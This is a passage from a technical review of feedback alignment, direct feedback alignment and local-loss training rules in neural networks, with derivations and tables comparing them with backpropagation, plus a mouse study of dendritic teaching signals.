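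Testing this requires knowing whether each neuron should become more or less active, which is usually impossible in a brain. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* by deciding themselves which neurons should become more active and which less. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, *Nature* published the study in its 25 February 2026 issue.

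Researchers picked eight or ten neurons in each of six mice and divided each mouse's neurons at random into two equal groups. Activity in one group rotated a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the other rotated it away. The mouse earned sugar water if the pattern reached the target within 28 seconds. Over 14 days the mice succeeded more often, mainly by reducing activity in the second group.

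The researchers looked for teaching signals in the apical dendrites, long branches that receive much of the feedback from other brain areas. A dendrite is usually active when its cell body is, so they measured how much stronger or weaker each dendritic response was than the cell body's activity predicted. In the first group, dendritic responses were relatively stronger while the error was shrinking, and in the second, while it was growing. A single broadcast signal would not produce this opposite pattern, which appeared in all six mice.

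In other mice, Francioni and colleagues used light to activate inhibitory cells that suppress these dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn. But the inhibition also made the neurons less active overall, so the loss of a teaching signal may not be the only reason the mice failed to learn.

If these are teaching signals, fixed random feedback does not explain them well. FA changes the outgoing weights so that they align with the signal. Here the experimenters had randomly assigned each neuron a fixed effect on the pattern, so the feedback would have had to adapt to each neuron's role.

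The signals are also weak. A classifier using the dendritic measurements could predict with 57% accuracy whether a trial was about to succeed, compared with 50% for guessing. The signals followed how the error was changing rather than the error itself, unlike in standard backpropagation. Francioni and colleagues have not shown where the signals come from, or that they change synapses rather than contributing to current activity. They also note that the results could fit target propagation, in which each neuron receives a target activity instead of an error.

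The experiment also does not show how a signal could reach a neuron whose effect on behaviour passes through many others. The chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, so they were more like a network's output units than its hidden units.

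## The proposal that feedback alignment writes label information into the hidden layer

Feedback alignment (FA) sends the output error, which carries information about the label, to the hidden units through a random matrix. In *Learning with augmented target information* (2023), Cheng and Brown proposed that FA works because this feedback writes label information into the hidden activity, whether or not the updates agree with the gradient. A short calculation shows that random feedback can write this information even when it has the wrong sign. But the network's own output improves only once the readout has aligned with the feedback, so the proposal adds to the gradient-based explanation without replacing it.

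### The frozen readout

Cheng and Brown trained the incoming weights of a network with one hidden layer and left the readout at its starting values. They argued as follows:

1. With the readout frozen, FA does not improve the network's performance.
2. Backpropagation does improve it, even with the same frozen readout. If FA worked by approximating backpropagation, it should have a similar effect.
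3. A new linear regression from the hidden activity to the labels nevertheless gets better as FA trains the incoming weights.
4. The feedback must therefore be helping in some other way, by adding information about the labels to the hidden layer.

They measured the regression by R², a form of usable information, so it can rise even where the strict I(T;Y) is constant.

The reasoning is sound for this network. Only the incoming weights change, so if the updates had been well aligned with the gradient, the loss would have fallen. Something other than gradient descent on the network's own loss must have improved the regression. But in ordinary feedback alignment the readout learns too, and according to the usual explanation, that learning produces the alignment. Results from a network with a frozen readout therefore cannot show that alignment is unimportant in normal training.

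Cheng and Brown generalised from this result. If training means finding hidden activity that predicts the labels, then any feedback path that reliably carries the label should be good enough, even one that is nothing like backpropagation.

### Activities that move freely

To study the feedback by itself, Cheng and Brown ran simulations with no input and no encoder. In one, each of 100,000 examples had six hidden activities and one target number, all drawn independently from the range −0.5 to 0.5. The activities themselves then moved in the direction of the feedback. In most cases the network's own loss exploded, while the loss of a newly fitted regression fell.

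The idealised equation behind this simulation has an exact solution, which explains both results. Write h for the list of activities on one example, y for its target, w for the frozen readout weights and B for the feedback weights. With very small steps,

dh/dt = B (y − w·h)

Let c = w·B be the overlap between the readout and the feedback. The error y − w·h changes in proportion to exp(−ct), and adding up the movement gives

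h(t) = h(0) − B (w·h(0) − y) s

s = (1 − exp(−ct)) / c

The error shrinks if c is positive and grows if c is negative, because a negative c gives the feedback the wrong sign. But s is positive in both cases, so the activity always gains a positive multiple of By.

Suppose there are two hidden units, the feedback weights are 2 and 0, and the readout weights are −0.25 and 1. Then c = −0.5. The second unit receives no feedback and never changes. After a time of 4, the first unit's activity is

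h₁(4) = 7.39 h₁(0) + 25.6 (y − h₂)

The network's error is now 7.39 times its starting size. But a new readout can divide h₁ by 25.6 and add h₂, which gives y + 0.289 h₁(0), the target plus a little noise from the first unit's starting activity.

The same calculation works for any number of units. If the starting activities and the target are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, the best new linear readout leaves this share of the target's variance unexplained:

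a² / (1 + a²), where a = c / (|B| (exp(ct) − 1))

The table shows three cases with |B| = 2 and t = 4. The last column gives the mutual information, which is −½ log₂ of the unexplained share if all the starting values are normally distributed.

| Overlap c | Network's own squared error, relative to the start | Variance a new readout leaves unexplained | Information about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
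| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.2% | 4.7 bits |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5% | 3.0 bits |
| −0.5 | 55 | 8% | 1.8 bits |

All three start with no information about the target. Feedback of the wrong sign makes the network's own answers much worse but still makes the target easy to decode. It is less efficient because it also magnifies the starting activity. With c = −0.5, the unexplained share never falls below about 6%, while with c = 0.5 it shrinks towards zero.

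Backpropagation would replace B with w in this equation, so c would be |w|², which is never negative. Backpropagation therefore always moves the activity in a direction the current readout can use. FA is not guaranteed to do this until the readout changes.

### Activities that have to come from the input

The simulation uses the target directly to compute each activity. A real hidden layer has to compute its activity from the input alone, including for new inputs whose labels it never receives.

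With linear hidden units, one FA step on a training set changes the activity for an input x by

η B × average of eᵢ (xᵢ·x)

where the average runs over the training examples. The activity moves according to the errors on similar inputs, not just the error on x. If all the training inputs are at right angles to each other, each training activity responds only to its own error, as in the simulation. But a new input at right angles to all of them then keeps exactly the activity it had before training. In that case the layer has absorbed the training labels and learned nothing that applies to new examples.

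The simulated activities and targets were independent at the start, so the matching experiment in a real network is to train it on random labels. Hao and colleagues did this with direct feedback alignment (DFA) on CIFAR-10, drawing new random labels for every batch. After three epochs, the size of the hidden activity at the top of the network had grown from about 9 to about 14,500, but accuracy was still at chance. FA also stayed at chance while its activity grew to about 130,000. The feedback contained the labels and greatly changed the activity, but the encoder could not connect the labels to anything in the images.

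*Closed-Form Feedback-Free Learning with Forward Projection* (2025) describes a later method that builds a target for each hidden layer from two random projections, one of the previous layer's activity and one of the label. Under certain assumptions, anyone who knows the projections can recover the label from the target. Recovering the label from the layer's actual activity also requires that activity to be close to the target, which depends on how well the layer can predict the target from its input.

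The free-movement result can still hold in a real network under strong conditions. Suppose the hidden units are linear, the correct answer is a linear function of the inputs, and the inputs are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. If each step averages over all possible inputs, the average of eᵢ (xᵢ·x) equals the error on x. Every activity then follows the free equation, even for inputs the network has never received.

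If this network has many inputs and only a few hidden units, its random initial activity carries almost no information about the label, and the percentages in the table hold approximately. So a real encoder with a frozen readout can gain label information from random feedback, even when that feedback raises the network's own loss. In this network the literal I(T;Y) also increases, because before training the narrow layer had lost most of the input's information about the label. With at least as many hidden units as inputs, there would usually be no information to gain, since a linear readout could already extract the label before training.

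This calculation supports Cheng and Brown's central observation better than their simulation does, but its conditions exclude most tasks of interest. Real images have strongly correlated pixels, so the feedback would write a distorted version of the error, and image labels are not linear functions of the pixels.

### Three replacements for the feedback matrix

Cheng and Brown used their theory to design three variants of FA:

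- **Noisy feedback:** random noise changes the matrix B during training.
- **Network feedback:** the signal passes through a fixed random network with three layers of tanh units instead of a matrix.
- **Label-only feedback:** the hidden layer receives the label, projected through B, in place of the error.

They tested these variants on the 12-bit task of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby and on MNIST digits. The network for the 12-bit task had layers of 12, 8, 4 and 2 units. For MNIST, they used a convolutional network followed by layers of 128, 64 and 32 units and a readout with ten outputs. They also turned both tasks into single-output regression problems, relabelling the digits as 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9. All the variants reduced the loss and performed comparably to FA and backpropagation. On the regression tasks, label-only feedback and FA reached similar accuracy.

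But Cheng and Brown used random feedback only from the readout to the last hidden layer, and trained everything below that layer by exact backpropagation. In the 12-8-4-2 network, the signal passed through one random matrix and then through the transpose of the real weights between the layers of 4 and 8 units. They chose this design to isolate the effect of the feedback on one hidden layer, but it means the experiments cannot show that random feedback would write useful label information into the earlier layers.

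Results from Lin and colleagues suggest that DFA's accuracy depends heavily on the number of places where random feedback enters the network. With ResNet-32 divided into 16 modules, DFA reached the accuracies given earlier, 60.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.2% on CIFAR-100. With four modules, it reached 72.7% and 27.2%.

The label-only variant contained more than a random projection of the label. Cheng and Brown subtracted the average signal and added a term that pushes the activities for different examples apart. This term could itself make the examples easier to classify, whatever the feedback matrix contributes. In the network experiments, they also multiplied the label signal by one minus the current accuracy to keep the updates from growing too large after the network had learned the task. The signal therefore included some information about performance.

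Without that term, label-only feedback also follows a gradient. Because backpropagation trains the encoder, each update moves up the gradient of the average overlap between the hidden activity and the projected label, not the gradient of the network's error. Direct random target projection, an earlier rule that Cheng and Brown acknowledge, sends a similar signal to every hidden layer.

In *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment*, Reddy, Sabatini and Safaai (2026) show why subtracting the average is important. They trained a network with three layers of 300 tanh units on MNIST and replaced each output error by its sign. With their choice of outputs, the sign depends only on the label, so this is label-only feedback. After 3,000 updates, accuracy was 75%, and the activities for different images were still nearly parallel. Subtracting the average signal over each batch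 raised accuracy to 90%, although the feedback contained the label in both cases.

Cheng and Brown acknowledge a limit of the noisy variant, which is that they kept the noise small, so the matrix stayed close to a fixed average. Baldi and colleagues found that FA hardly trains the hidden layers when every batch uses an entirely new matrix. For example, in the free equation with |B| = 2, an overlap of zero, and 400 steps of size 0.01, a new readout leaves 1.5% of the target's variance unexplained if the matrix is fixed, because the steps add up. If the matrix changes at every step, the movements mostly cancel, and about 86% remains unexplained.

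Cheng and Brown also suggested biological uses for the variants. Noisy feedback might model representational drift, in which neurons' activity patterns change over time but carry the same information. Network feedback might describe signals that pass through several neurons, or through the branches of one complicated neuron. Label-only feedback does not depend on the readout's current output, so the hidden layer and the readout would not have to update in step.

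### How Cheng and Brown measured the information

Cheng and Brown estimated mutual information by sorting activities into bins of width 0.1. They noted that the estimates depend on the bin size but reported the same overall trend at different sizes. Geiger explains that such estimates often reflect the geometry of the activities more closely than their true mutual information.

The free simulation shows how far off these estimates can be. Each of the six units has activities between −0.5 and 0.5, sorted into ten bins, so there are a million possible patterns. With 100,000 examples, about nine in ten have a unique pattern at the start. If the method treats the whole pattern as one value, as the original version did, each unique pattern appears to identify its target perfectly. The estimate would begin at about 3.2 bits out of a possible 3.3, although the true value is zero. It could then rise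 slightly only because the activities spread out and fewer examples shared a pattern.

The MNIST layer has 32 units, so most images could have their own patterns there too. Cheng and Brown reported that mutual information peaked after one epoch on the MNIST regression task, under both backpropagation and label-only feedback. This early peak may reflect the estimator more than what the layers had learned.

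They acknowledged several of these difficulties. Mutual information is hard to compute, and they did not think it a realistic training objective for practical networks. Some of their networks performed equally well even though their estimated information differed. They used regression loss as a substitute for mutual information, but conceded that it misses nonlinear relationships in more complex tasks. The regression results are still their best evidence, because a linear readout measures something that the network's own readout could in principle learn to use.

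### What an untrained layer already provides

A random layer often has a lot of usable label information before training. To show that FA adds more, an experiment needs to compare the trained layer with the same layer at its starting weights, testing both on new examples. In the frozen-readout experiment, the rise in R² from its starting value provides part of this comparison. Cheng and Brown compared the three variants' performance with that of backpropagation, which does not show how much the encoder's training contributed. They cite their earlier work, in which FA-based rules outperformed echo state networks, whose hidden connections are random and fixed, but that work used recurrent networks trained on other tasks.

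Reddy and colleagues provide the missing comparison for DFA on MNIST. They froze the network at three points, fitted a new linear readout to its last hidden layer using 10,000 training images, and tested it on 5,000 others:

| Point in training | Accuracy of a new linear readout | Covariance between activity and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.3% | 0.30 |
| Early collapse | 88.6% | 0.014 |
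| After 3,000 updates | 92.4% | 10.6 |

Training added label information to the hidden layer, but it raised a linear readout's accuracy on new images by only about three percentage points. The untrained layer already provided most of the information the readout could use. The covariance figures are sums of squares, so they depend on the size of the activities. The covariance first fell by a factor of about 20 and then rose to 35 times its starting value. An experimenter who measured only the covariance could conclude that the layer had lost nearly all its label information early in training, even though a new readout could still extract nearly as much as before.

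The early collapse shows that the first feedback signals need not be helpful. The network's ten outputs start near 0.5, but each digit appears in only about one image in ten. Nearly all the outputs are therefore too high, and this makes the largest part of the error the same for every image. Random feedback sends this shared error to the hidden units with different strengths and pushes many of them into saturation. The shared error contains information about how common the digits are, but not about which digit each image shows.

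Reddy and colleagues also found that a layer can keep its decodable information even when the network's own readout can make little use of it. They froze the hidden layer at the collapse and trained the existing readout for 3,000 more updates, but it reached only 20.0% accuracy, compared with 63.4% when they did the same with the untrained layer. The differences between the collapsed activities were too small for the readout to learn much from at its learning rate. Centring the activities and scaling them up raised accuracy to 80.1%. A newly fitted regression avoids this problem because it solves for the best weights directly.

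In very wide networks, FA can fit its training data while the hidden layer barely changes. *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights* proves this for networks with one hidden layer that has far more units than there are training examples. The error falls to zero exponentially fast, but each hidden unit's weights change by an amount roughly proportional to one over the square root of the width. Alignment also weakens as width increases, and a readout of the untrained layer could already fit all the training examples, so the result can be explained without alignment or added label information.

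### Using the label requires alignment

In most networks of interest the hidden layer does change, and the free equation then ties the two explanations together. Feedback adds the target to the activity as sBy. Suppose a new readout w′ recovers the target from this addition. It must turn sBy into y, so

w′·B = 1/s

Since s is always positive, the new readout has a positive overlap with the feedback weights, even if the old one had a negative overlap. In the two-unit example, the overlap was −0.5 with the frozen readout and is 2/25.6, or about 0.08, with the new one. The best regression, which allows for the remaining noise, has a slightly smaller but still positive overlap. A readout that has learned to use the label information is therefore already aligned with the feedback, so FA reduces the loss if the hidden layer resumes learning with this readout.

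Lillicrap and colleagues had demonstrated this sequence in 2016 by training a network in three phases: only the hidden layer, then only the readout, then only the hidden layer again. Hidden-layer learning became effective in the third phase. The phases separate the steps by which alignment usually develops, in which B shapes the incoming weights and those weights then shape the readout. Cheng and Brown describe the first phase as adding information about the labels. Both descriptions are correct, since each update to the incoming weights is the product of B, the error and the input.

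The third phase is harder to explain with the information-based account alone. The feedback matrix was the same in the first and third phases and carried the error equally well in both, but the readout had changed, and the alignment had changed with it.

If the readout is fixed, whether the network's output improves depends on how well the feedback weights align with the readout. Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022), in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, simulated a task in which a network's activity moves a cursor through a readout set by the experimenter, as in experiments where a monkey controls a cursor through electrodes in its brain. The network could learn whenever its feedback weights partly matched the readout, and it learned faster when the match was closer. Label information written in directions that had no effect on the readout would not have moved the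 cursor.

Chu and Bacho found the same dependence when they rotated the gradients of a backpropagation network. After one epoch on MNIST, hidden updates at right angles to the gradient gave about the same accuracy as training the last layer alone. Updates at larger angles quickly reduced accuracy to chance, even though they also contained label information. At these larger angles, the feedback changes with the readout, so the hidden layer keeps moving against the readout. Feedback alignment keeps its feedback matrix fixed, which gives the readout time to align with it.

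Label structure and alignment also rise together in theoretical calculations. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks*, calculated how very wide networks learn under several rules. They tracked a table that records, for each pair of examples, how much a training step on one changes the output for the other, and measured how closely this table matched the labels. In a network trained on ten random inputs, FA began with the lowest match of the rules they compared and ended with a higher one than gradient descent. FA's alignment with the gradient rose from zero during the same training run.

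They also found that FA changed the features more when the feedback weights started out less correlated with the forward weights. Similarly, in the free equation, if c is positive and fixed, the activity has to move a total distance proportional to 1/c before the error disappears, so poorer alignment means more movement. A large change in the hidden layer can therefore be a sign of inefficient feedback.

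### Telling the two explanations apart

Label information and alignment tend to grow together, so an experiment would have to change one while holding the other constant.

One way to separate the effects of label information and alignment is to compare feedback paths that carry the label equally well but differ in how closely they match the layers above. Cheng and Brown describe all their variants as noisy but sufficient channels for the label, which suggests that the exact form of the channel should matter little. Lin and colleagues' results on harder tasks are evidence against this. With 100 classes, a random matrix feeding a layer of at least 100 units almost always preserves the whole error. Yet a small convolutional network reached 36.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with DFA, 47.9% with their learned feedback, NDFA, and 51.4% with backpropagation. NDFA's feedback also varies with the input,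 so better alignment may not be the only reason for its gain over DFA. But the gain can't come from extra label information in the signal, because the random matrix had already delivered all of it.

Chu and Bacho made the opposite comparison, holding alignment constant, and found that FA beat rotated backpropagation over the first five updates. FA plausibly had this early advantage because it writes label information consistently, but they did not measure how much label information the hidden layers contained.

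Timing could also help tell the two explanations apart. If the hidden layer gains label information before its updates align with the gradient, a new readout should improve on unseen examples while the angle between the updates and the gradient is still 90 degrees or more. If alignment comes first, the readout should improve only after the angle falls below 90 degrees. Reddy and colleagues measured both quantities in the same network. In the last hidden layer, more units regained their sensitivity while alignment was still close to zero, and alignment rose afterwards. But they fitted new readouts at only three points, too few to show whether the readouts improved before alignment did.

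A new readout might also improve for another reason. According to *Explaining the Learning Dynamics of Direct Feedback Alignment*, DFA's random feedback matrices themselves work well as readouts of the hidden layers. The rule may therefore be training each layer to suit this particular linear readout, and any rise in label information would be a consequence.

Cheng and Brown's proposal seems to have received no direct test since 2023. Reddy and colleagues compare their results with several earlier accounts of alignment but do not cite it. A direct test would repeat the frozen-readout experiment with random feedback in every layer, choose readouts with positive, zero and negative overlap, and compare new readouts of the trained and untrained layers on unseen examples. The free equation predicts that decodability will improve in all three cases when a narrow layer has lost label information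 and the inputs are nearly uncorrelated. It makes no such prediction for deep networks trained on natural images, where FA most needs explaining because it often fails.

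## Direct feedback alignment as training a readout at every layer

Direct feedback alignment (DFA) carries the output error to a hidden layer through a fixed random matrix B, which has one row per unit and one column per class. Its transpose, Bᵀ, turns the layer's activity into one score per class, so it can serve as a readout. DFA roughly follows the gradient of how well this readout predicts the label, and that predictive performance sets a lower bound on the label information in the layer.

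### The gradient of a local readout

Write h for the layer's activity on one example and y for the label, as a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The readout turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by their total:

q = softmax(Bᵀh)

With natural logarithms, the negative gradient of the readout's cross-entropy with respect to the scores is y − q. The chain rule carries this back to the activity through B:

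| Rule | Signal to the hidden layer |
|---|---|
| Steepest descent for the local readout | B(y − q) |
| DFA | B(y − ŷ) |

The signals differ only in whether they compare the label with q, the prediction from the layer's own readout, or ŷ, the prediction from the whole network. If q and ŷ were equal, DFA would perform exact gradient descent on the readout's cross-entropy, CE. This would raise the lower bound in I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − CE, but not necessarily I(T;Y) itself. Choosing B fixes this objective before training starts, whereas Shoji and colleagues construct their matrices from the updates those matrices are meant to describe.

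The predictions don't have to be very similar. Let a be the total probability that q gives to the wrong classes, and let p be the list of shares in which it divides that total among them. Then, with the correct class first, y − q = a(1, −p). Similarly, y − ŷ = a′(1, −p′) if the network's output is also a softmax. The cosine of the angle between the two errors is

(1 + p·p′) / √((1 + |p|²)(1 + |p′|²))

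The product p·p′ is never negative and neither squared length exceeds 1, so the cosine is at least 1/2 and the angle is at most 60 degrees. The angle reaches 60 degrees when the readout and the network put all their probability on two different wrong classes. If the readout puts all its probability on a wrong class while the network divides its probability equally among ten classes, the angle is about 42 degrees.

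In a wide layer, random columns of B have nearly equal lengths and are nearly at right angles, so multiplying by B roughly preserves these angles. Moving the activity slightly along the DFA signal then improves the local readout on that example, however different q and ŷ are. This argument fails in a layer with fewer units than classes, because the columns cannot all be at right angles. Launay, Poli and Krzakala (2019) found in *Principled Training of Neural Networks with Direct Feedback Alignment* that narrow layers prevent alignment with the gradient, and suggested that this may be why such methods had not scaled to large convolutional networks.

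DFA still does not reliably maximise the bound. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 98% and the local readout gives it only 20%, the DFA signal is about 40 times shorter than the readout's own signal would be. The layer therefore almost stops learning when the network succeeds, even if its own readout is still poor. Examples also share weights, so an update that helps one can harm another. Suppose two images are nearly identical but have different labels, and the network is wrong about one while the local readout is wrong about the other. DFA then changes the weights mainly to suit the image the network got wrong, which can make the local readout worse on average.

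### Why this fits DFA better than feedback alignment

In layer-by-layer feedback alignment (FA), the signal to an early layer also depends on the slopes of the units in the layers above. These slopes vary with the input, so the matrix from the error to the early layer changes with each example and doesn't correspond to any single fixed readout. Nøkland also points out that FA's signal to a layer vanishes when the layers above saturate, while DFA's continues as long as there is an output error.

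*Convergence Analysis and Implicit Regularization of Feedback Alignment for Deep Linear Networks* (2021) notes that feedback alignment and direct feedback alignment are the same in networks with one hidden layer and in deep linear networks. The activation functions in a linear network have slope 1, so feedback alignment multiplies the error by a product of fixed random matrices, which is itself a fixed matrix.

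Nøkland's original paper on DFA already contained a criterion for each layer. He proved that if each example's feedback direction stays constant, the updates increase the overlap between the layer's activity and that direction. This overlap, h·B(y − ŷ), equals (Bᵀh)·(y − ŷ), so it grows when the readout Bᵀh scores the correct class higher and the wrong classes lower. Nøkland argued that the direction should be fairly constant in classification, because the sign of each output's error never changes. His theorem does not guarantee that training converges.

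### Tests of the connection

Researchers at Google made the connection explicit in 2017. *Explaining the Learning Dynamics of Direct Feedback Alignment* describes DFA as a noisy version of a layer-by-layer method that they called Linear Aligned Feedback Systems (LAFS). They compared the two methods' update rules, then found in experiments that DFA's random feedback matrices worked well as readouts of the hidden layers and that the error vectors DFA and LAFS use were strongly correlated.

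The correlation is weaker evidence than it may appear, because if LAFS uses the local error y − q, the two errors can never be more than 60 degrees apart, even when the predictions have nothing in common. The matrices' success as readouts is more informative. A random readout of an untrained layer should do no better than guessing, and DFA never compares the readout's scores with the label. If the scores still become accurate, training must have shaped the layer's activity to suit the matrix.

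The Google researchers also used the connection to explain why DFA's updates come to align with the gradient. To take the simplest case, if Bᵀ has become a good readout of the last hidden layer, output weights trained to predict the same labels from the same activity are likely to come to resemble it. In deeper networks, Refinetti and colleagues found that alignment proceeds from the bottom layers to the top. This fits with local readouts, because each layer's readout depends on the layers below it but not on those above.

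The local readouts in Lin and colleagues' method, NDFA, are small trained networks whose predictions can be far from the main network's. After 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, the three local readouts in a small convolutional network had losses of 1.96, 1.46 and 1.08, from the earliest layer to the latest, while the main network's loss was 0.57. If these losses use natural logarithms and also hold for new images, the three layers contain at least about 0.5, 1.2 and 1.8 bits of label information, and the network's output at least 2.5, out of a maximum of 3.32. The early readouts were therefore much worse than the network, so their errors would have been a poor substitute for its error in size, if not in direction.

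### Sending only the label

If a hidden layer needs only a training signal within 90 degrees of the right one, computing that signal may not require the network's output. Frenkel, Lefebvre and Bol (2019) proposed direct random target projection (DRTP) in *Learning without feedback*. DRTP sends By to each hidden layer instead of B(y − ŷ), so each layer stores one random vector per class and uses the vector for the correct class as its signal. The output layer still learns from its actual error.

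They justify this by noting that softmax and sigmoid outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the error for the correct class is always positive and the error for every other class is always negative. The label therefore determines all the signs in advance. They first tested a version of DFA that sends only these signs. On an artificial task with ten classes, its error rate on new examples was 4.1%, compared with 3.5% for DFA, 1.9% for backpropagation and 9.6% for a network with untrained hidden layers.

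DRTP then replaces the nine values of −1 with zeros, which worked better on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Frenkel and colleagues explain that the nine wrong classes otherwise outweigh the correct one. The zeros also bring the signal closer to the local readout's ideal error, y − q. If q divides its wrong probability equally among the nine wrong classes, the label y is 18 degrees from this error, while the list of signs is 53 degrees from it. With a softmax readout, the label is never more than 45 degrees away.

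They also proved that DRTP's signals stay within 90 degrees of backpropagation's in a network with any number of linear hidden layers, if all weights start at zero. But the proof covers only training on a single example, so it doesn't show whether the rule can separate classes.

The table gives their error rates on test images. The fully connected networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| Task and network | Backpropagation | DFA | DRTP | Hidden layers untrained |
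|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.5% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 48.8% | 50.1% | 52.7% | 58.6% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with random filters | 29.8% | 30.0% | 32.7% | 44.9% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with trained filters | 25.3% | 31.4% | 35.8% | – |

DRTP trains fully connected layers usefully, but on CIFAR-10 it makes convolutional filters worse than random ones. On MNIST, training the filters with DRTP reduced the error rate from 1.8% to 1.5%, although the updates were at roughly 90 degrees to the gradient. Frenkel and colleagues had not expected this. The effect is small and the task is easy, but alignment with the gradient does not explain the improvement.

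The label also doesn't indicate how wrong the network is. DRTP gives the hidden layers the same feedback whether or not the network already classifies an example correctly, so learning stops only when the hidden units saturate and their slopes approach zero. Frenkel and colleagues therefore expect DRTP to work poorly with ReLUs, whose slope stays at 1 for any positive input. The argument about signs is also specific to classification, and the label-only feedback that Cheng and Brown used for regression needed extra terms.

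In return, each layer can update as soon as it has processed an example, without waiting for the layers above. A chip that Frenkel and colleagues built to learn this way needed only 16.8% more power and 11.8% more silicon area than it would have without learning.

The label may also be too simple a target for a wide layer. *Closed-Form Feedback-Free Learning with Forward Projection* used images of clothing in ten classes to test methods that fit each layer directly to a target. When the target was only a random projection of the label, performance got worse as the last hidden layer became wider. The paper suggests the cause is the targets' low rank, since ten classes give each layer only ten different targets. Targets that also included a projection of the previous layer's activity gave better results.

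### A classifier at every layer

Another option is to use the local readout's own error, B(y − q). *Deep supervised learning using local errors* (Mostafa, Ramesh and Cauwenberghs, 2017) attaches a fixed random classifier to each layer and trains the layer's incoming weights to reduce that classifier's error. No error signal passes from one layer to the layer below. The rule follows the exact gradient of each local loss, but not the gradient of the network's loss.

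On CIFAR-10, the local classifier had an error rate of 60.7% on the first convolutional layer and 19.4% on the third. The layers were therefore building on each other's features even though none received a signal from the layers above. The classifier on the last hidden layer had an error rate of 18.2%, compared with 20.9% for FA and 12.5% for backpropagation. Training the local classifiers as well reduced the 18.2% to 14.3%.

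Mostafa and colleagues also sent the local error back through a second random matrix, unrelated to the classifier. Error rates stayed close to chance. In FA, the readout can adapt to the feedback, but here both matrices were fixed. Giving the two matrices matching signs was enough to restore learning. The failure doesn't show that the layers lacked label information, because they tested only the fixed classifiers. In the free equation from the previous section, unrelated feedback can encode the label in the activity in a form that a new readout can use but the old one cannot.

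In *Training Neural Networks with Local Error Signals*, Nøkland and Eidnes (2019) combined a trained local classifier with another local loss, called similarity matching. For each batch, they passed the activities through a small extra layer, computed the correlation between every pair of examples, and compared these correlations with those computed from the labels. The loss is low when examples of the same class have similar activities and examples of different classes do not.

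Neither loss alone generally matched backpropagation in large convolutional networks, but the two together often did slightly better than backpropagation. The advantage was largest when data were scarce. On STL-10, with 5,000 labelled training images, the error rate was 20.5% with both losses and 33.1% with backpropagation. All the methods fitted that training set almost perfectly, so the local losses seem to have reduced overfitting.

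Nøkland and Eidnes ran each experiment only once and chose the settings to suit the combined loss, which may have favoured it. In a version without backpropagation, they used feedback alignment to carry the local error one step back to the layer and replaced the labels with random projections of them. With these changes, the error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.6% to 9.0%.

Local training also works on ImageNet. Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, trained each layer with a temporary classifier, then froze it and trained the next layer on its output. With linear classifiers, an eight-layer network classified 58.1% of images correctly, slightly more than AlexNet's 56.5%. They also cite an accuracy of 6.6% for feedback alignment on ImageNet.

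The table compares error rates on CIFAR-10 for local training and backpropagation in the same network:

| Local training | Local | Backpropagation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random classifiers | 18.2% | 12.5% | Mostafa and colleagues |
| Trained linear classifiers | 14.3% | 12.5% | Mostafa and colleagues |
| Trained linear classifiers, one layer at a time | 11.7% | 10.3% | Belilovsky and colleagues |
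| Trained linear classifiers | 8.4% | 6.0% | Nøkland and Eidnes |
| Trained classifiers and similarity matching | 5.6% | 6.0% | Nøkland and Eidnes |

These results show that layers can learn useful features without the gradient of the network's loss, by raising a lower bound on the information they carry about the labels. There was always a gap, though, when only linear classifiers were used.

### What a short-sighted layer discards

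One likely reason for the gap is that a feature can be useless to an immediate readout but essential to a later layer. Suppose there are three inputs, each +1 or −1. The label is x₁x₂, as in the XOR problem, and x₃ matches the label 80% of the time. The first layer can copy only two of the three inputs. A linear readout gets 0 bits from x₁ and x₂ together, but about 0.278 bits from x₃. A layer trained for that readout will keep x₃ and drop x₁ or x₂, so no later layer can be right more than 80% of the time. If the first layer had kept x₁ and x₂, the next layer could have multiplied them and identified the label every time.

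A local classifier with a hidden layer can solve XOR, so training with one would favour keeping x₁ and x₂ in the first layer. Belilovsky and colleagues found a similar effect on ImageNet, where adding one hidden layer to the temporary classifiers raised accuracy from 58.1% to 65.7%, and adding two raised it to 69.7%. With two hidden layers in the classifiers, the standard VGG-11 network reached 67.6%, close to the 67.9% it reached with backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, training with linear classifiers rather than deeper ones made the early layers easier to read linearly but the later layers harder, so maximising what a linear readout can use at every layer was not the best way to maximise it at the end.

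DFA's fixed readouts have the same weakness. Suppose the layers above already multiply two hidden units, h₁ = w₁x₁ and h₂ = w₂x₂, and both weights are 0.5. The output is 0.25x₁x₂, which has the right sign but is too small, so the error is 0.75x₁x₂. Backpropagation multiplies this error by the slope of the output with respect to h₁, which is 0.5x₂. The average change in w₁ is proportional to 0.375, so it grows as it should. DFA instead multiplies the error by a constant b. The average change in w₁ is proportional to the average of 0.75b·x₂, which is zero, so DFA never strengthens the feature.

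The derivatives of a nonlinear readout can vary with the activity, as backpropagation's slope does here. Lin and colleagues separated the effect of this from the effect of training the readouts, using readouts with the same number of weights. The table shows accuracy for ResNet-32 divided into four modules:

| Readout used for feedback | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, fixed | 73.9% | 37.8% |
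| Nonlinear, fixed | 76.0% | 40.1% |
| Linear, trained on the labels | 81.0% | 46.6% |
| Nonlinear, trained on the labels | 85.4% | 55.4% |
| (Backpropagation) | 92.2% | 68.0% |

Training the readouts helped more than making them nonlinear, and doing both helped most. On ImageNet, a small vision transformer divided into three modules reached 0.7% accuracy with DFA, 66.3% with NDFA and 73.6% with backpropagation.

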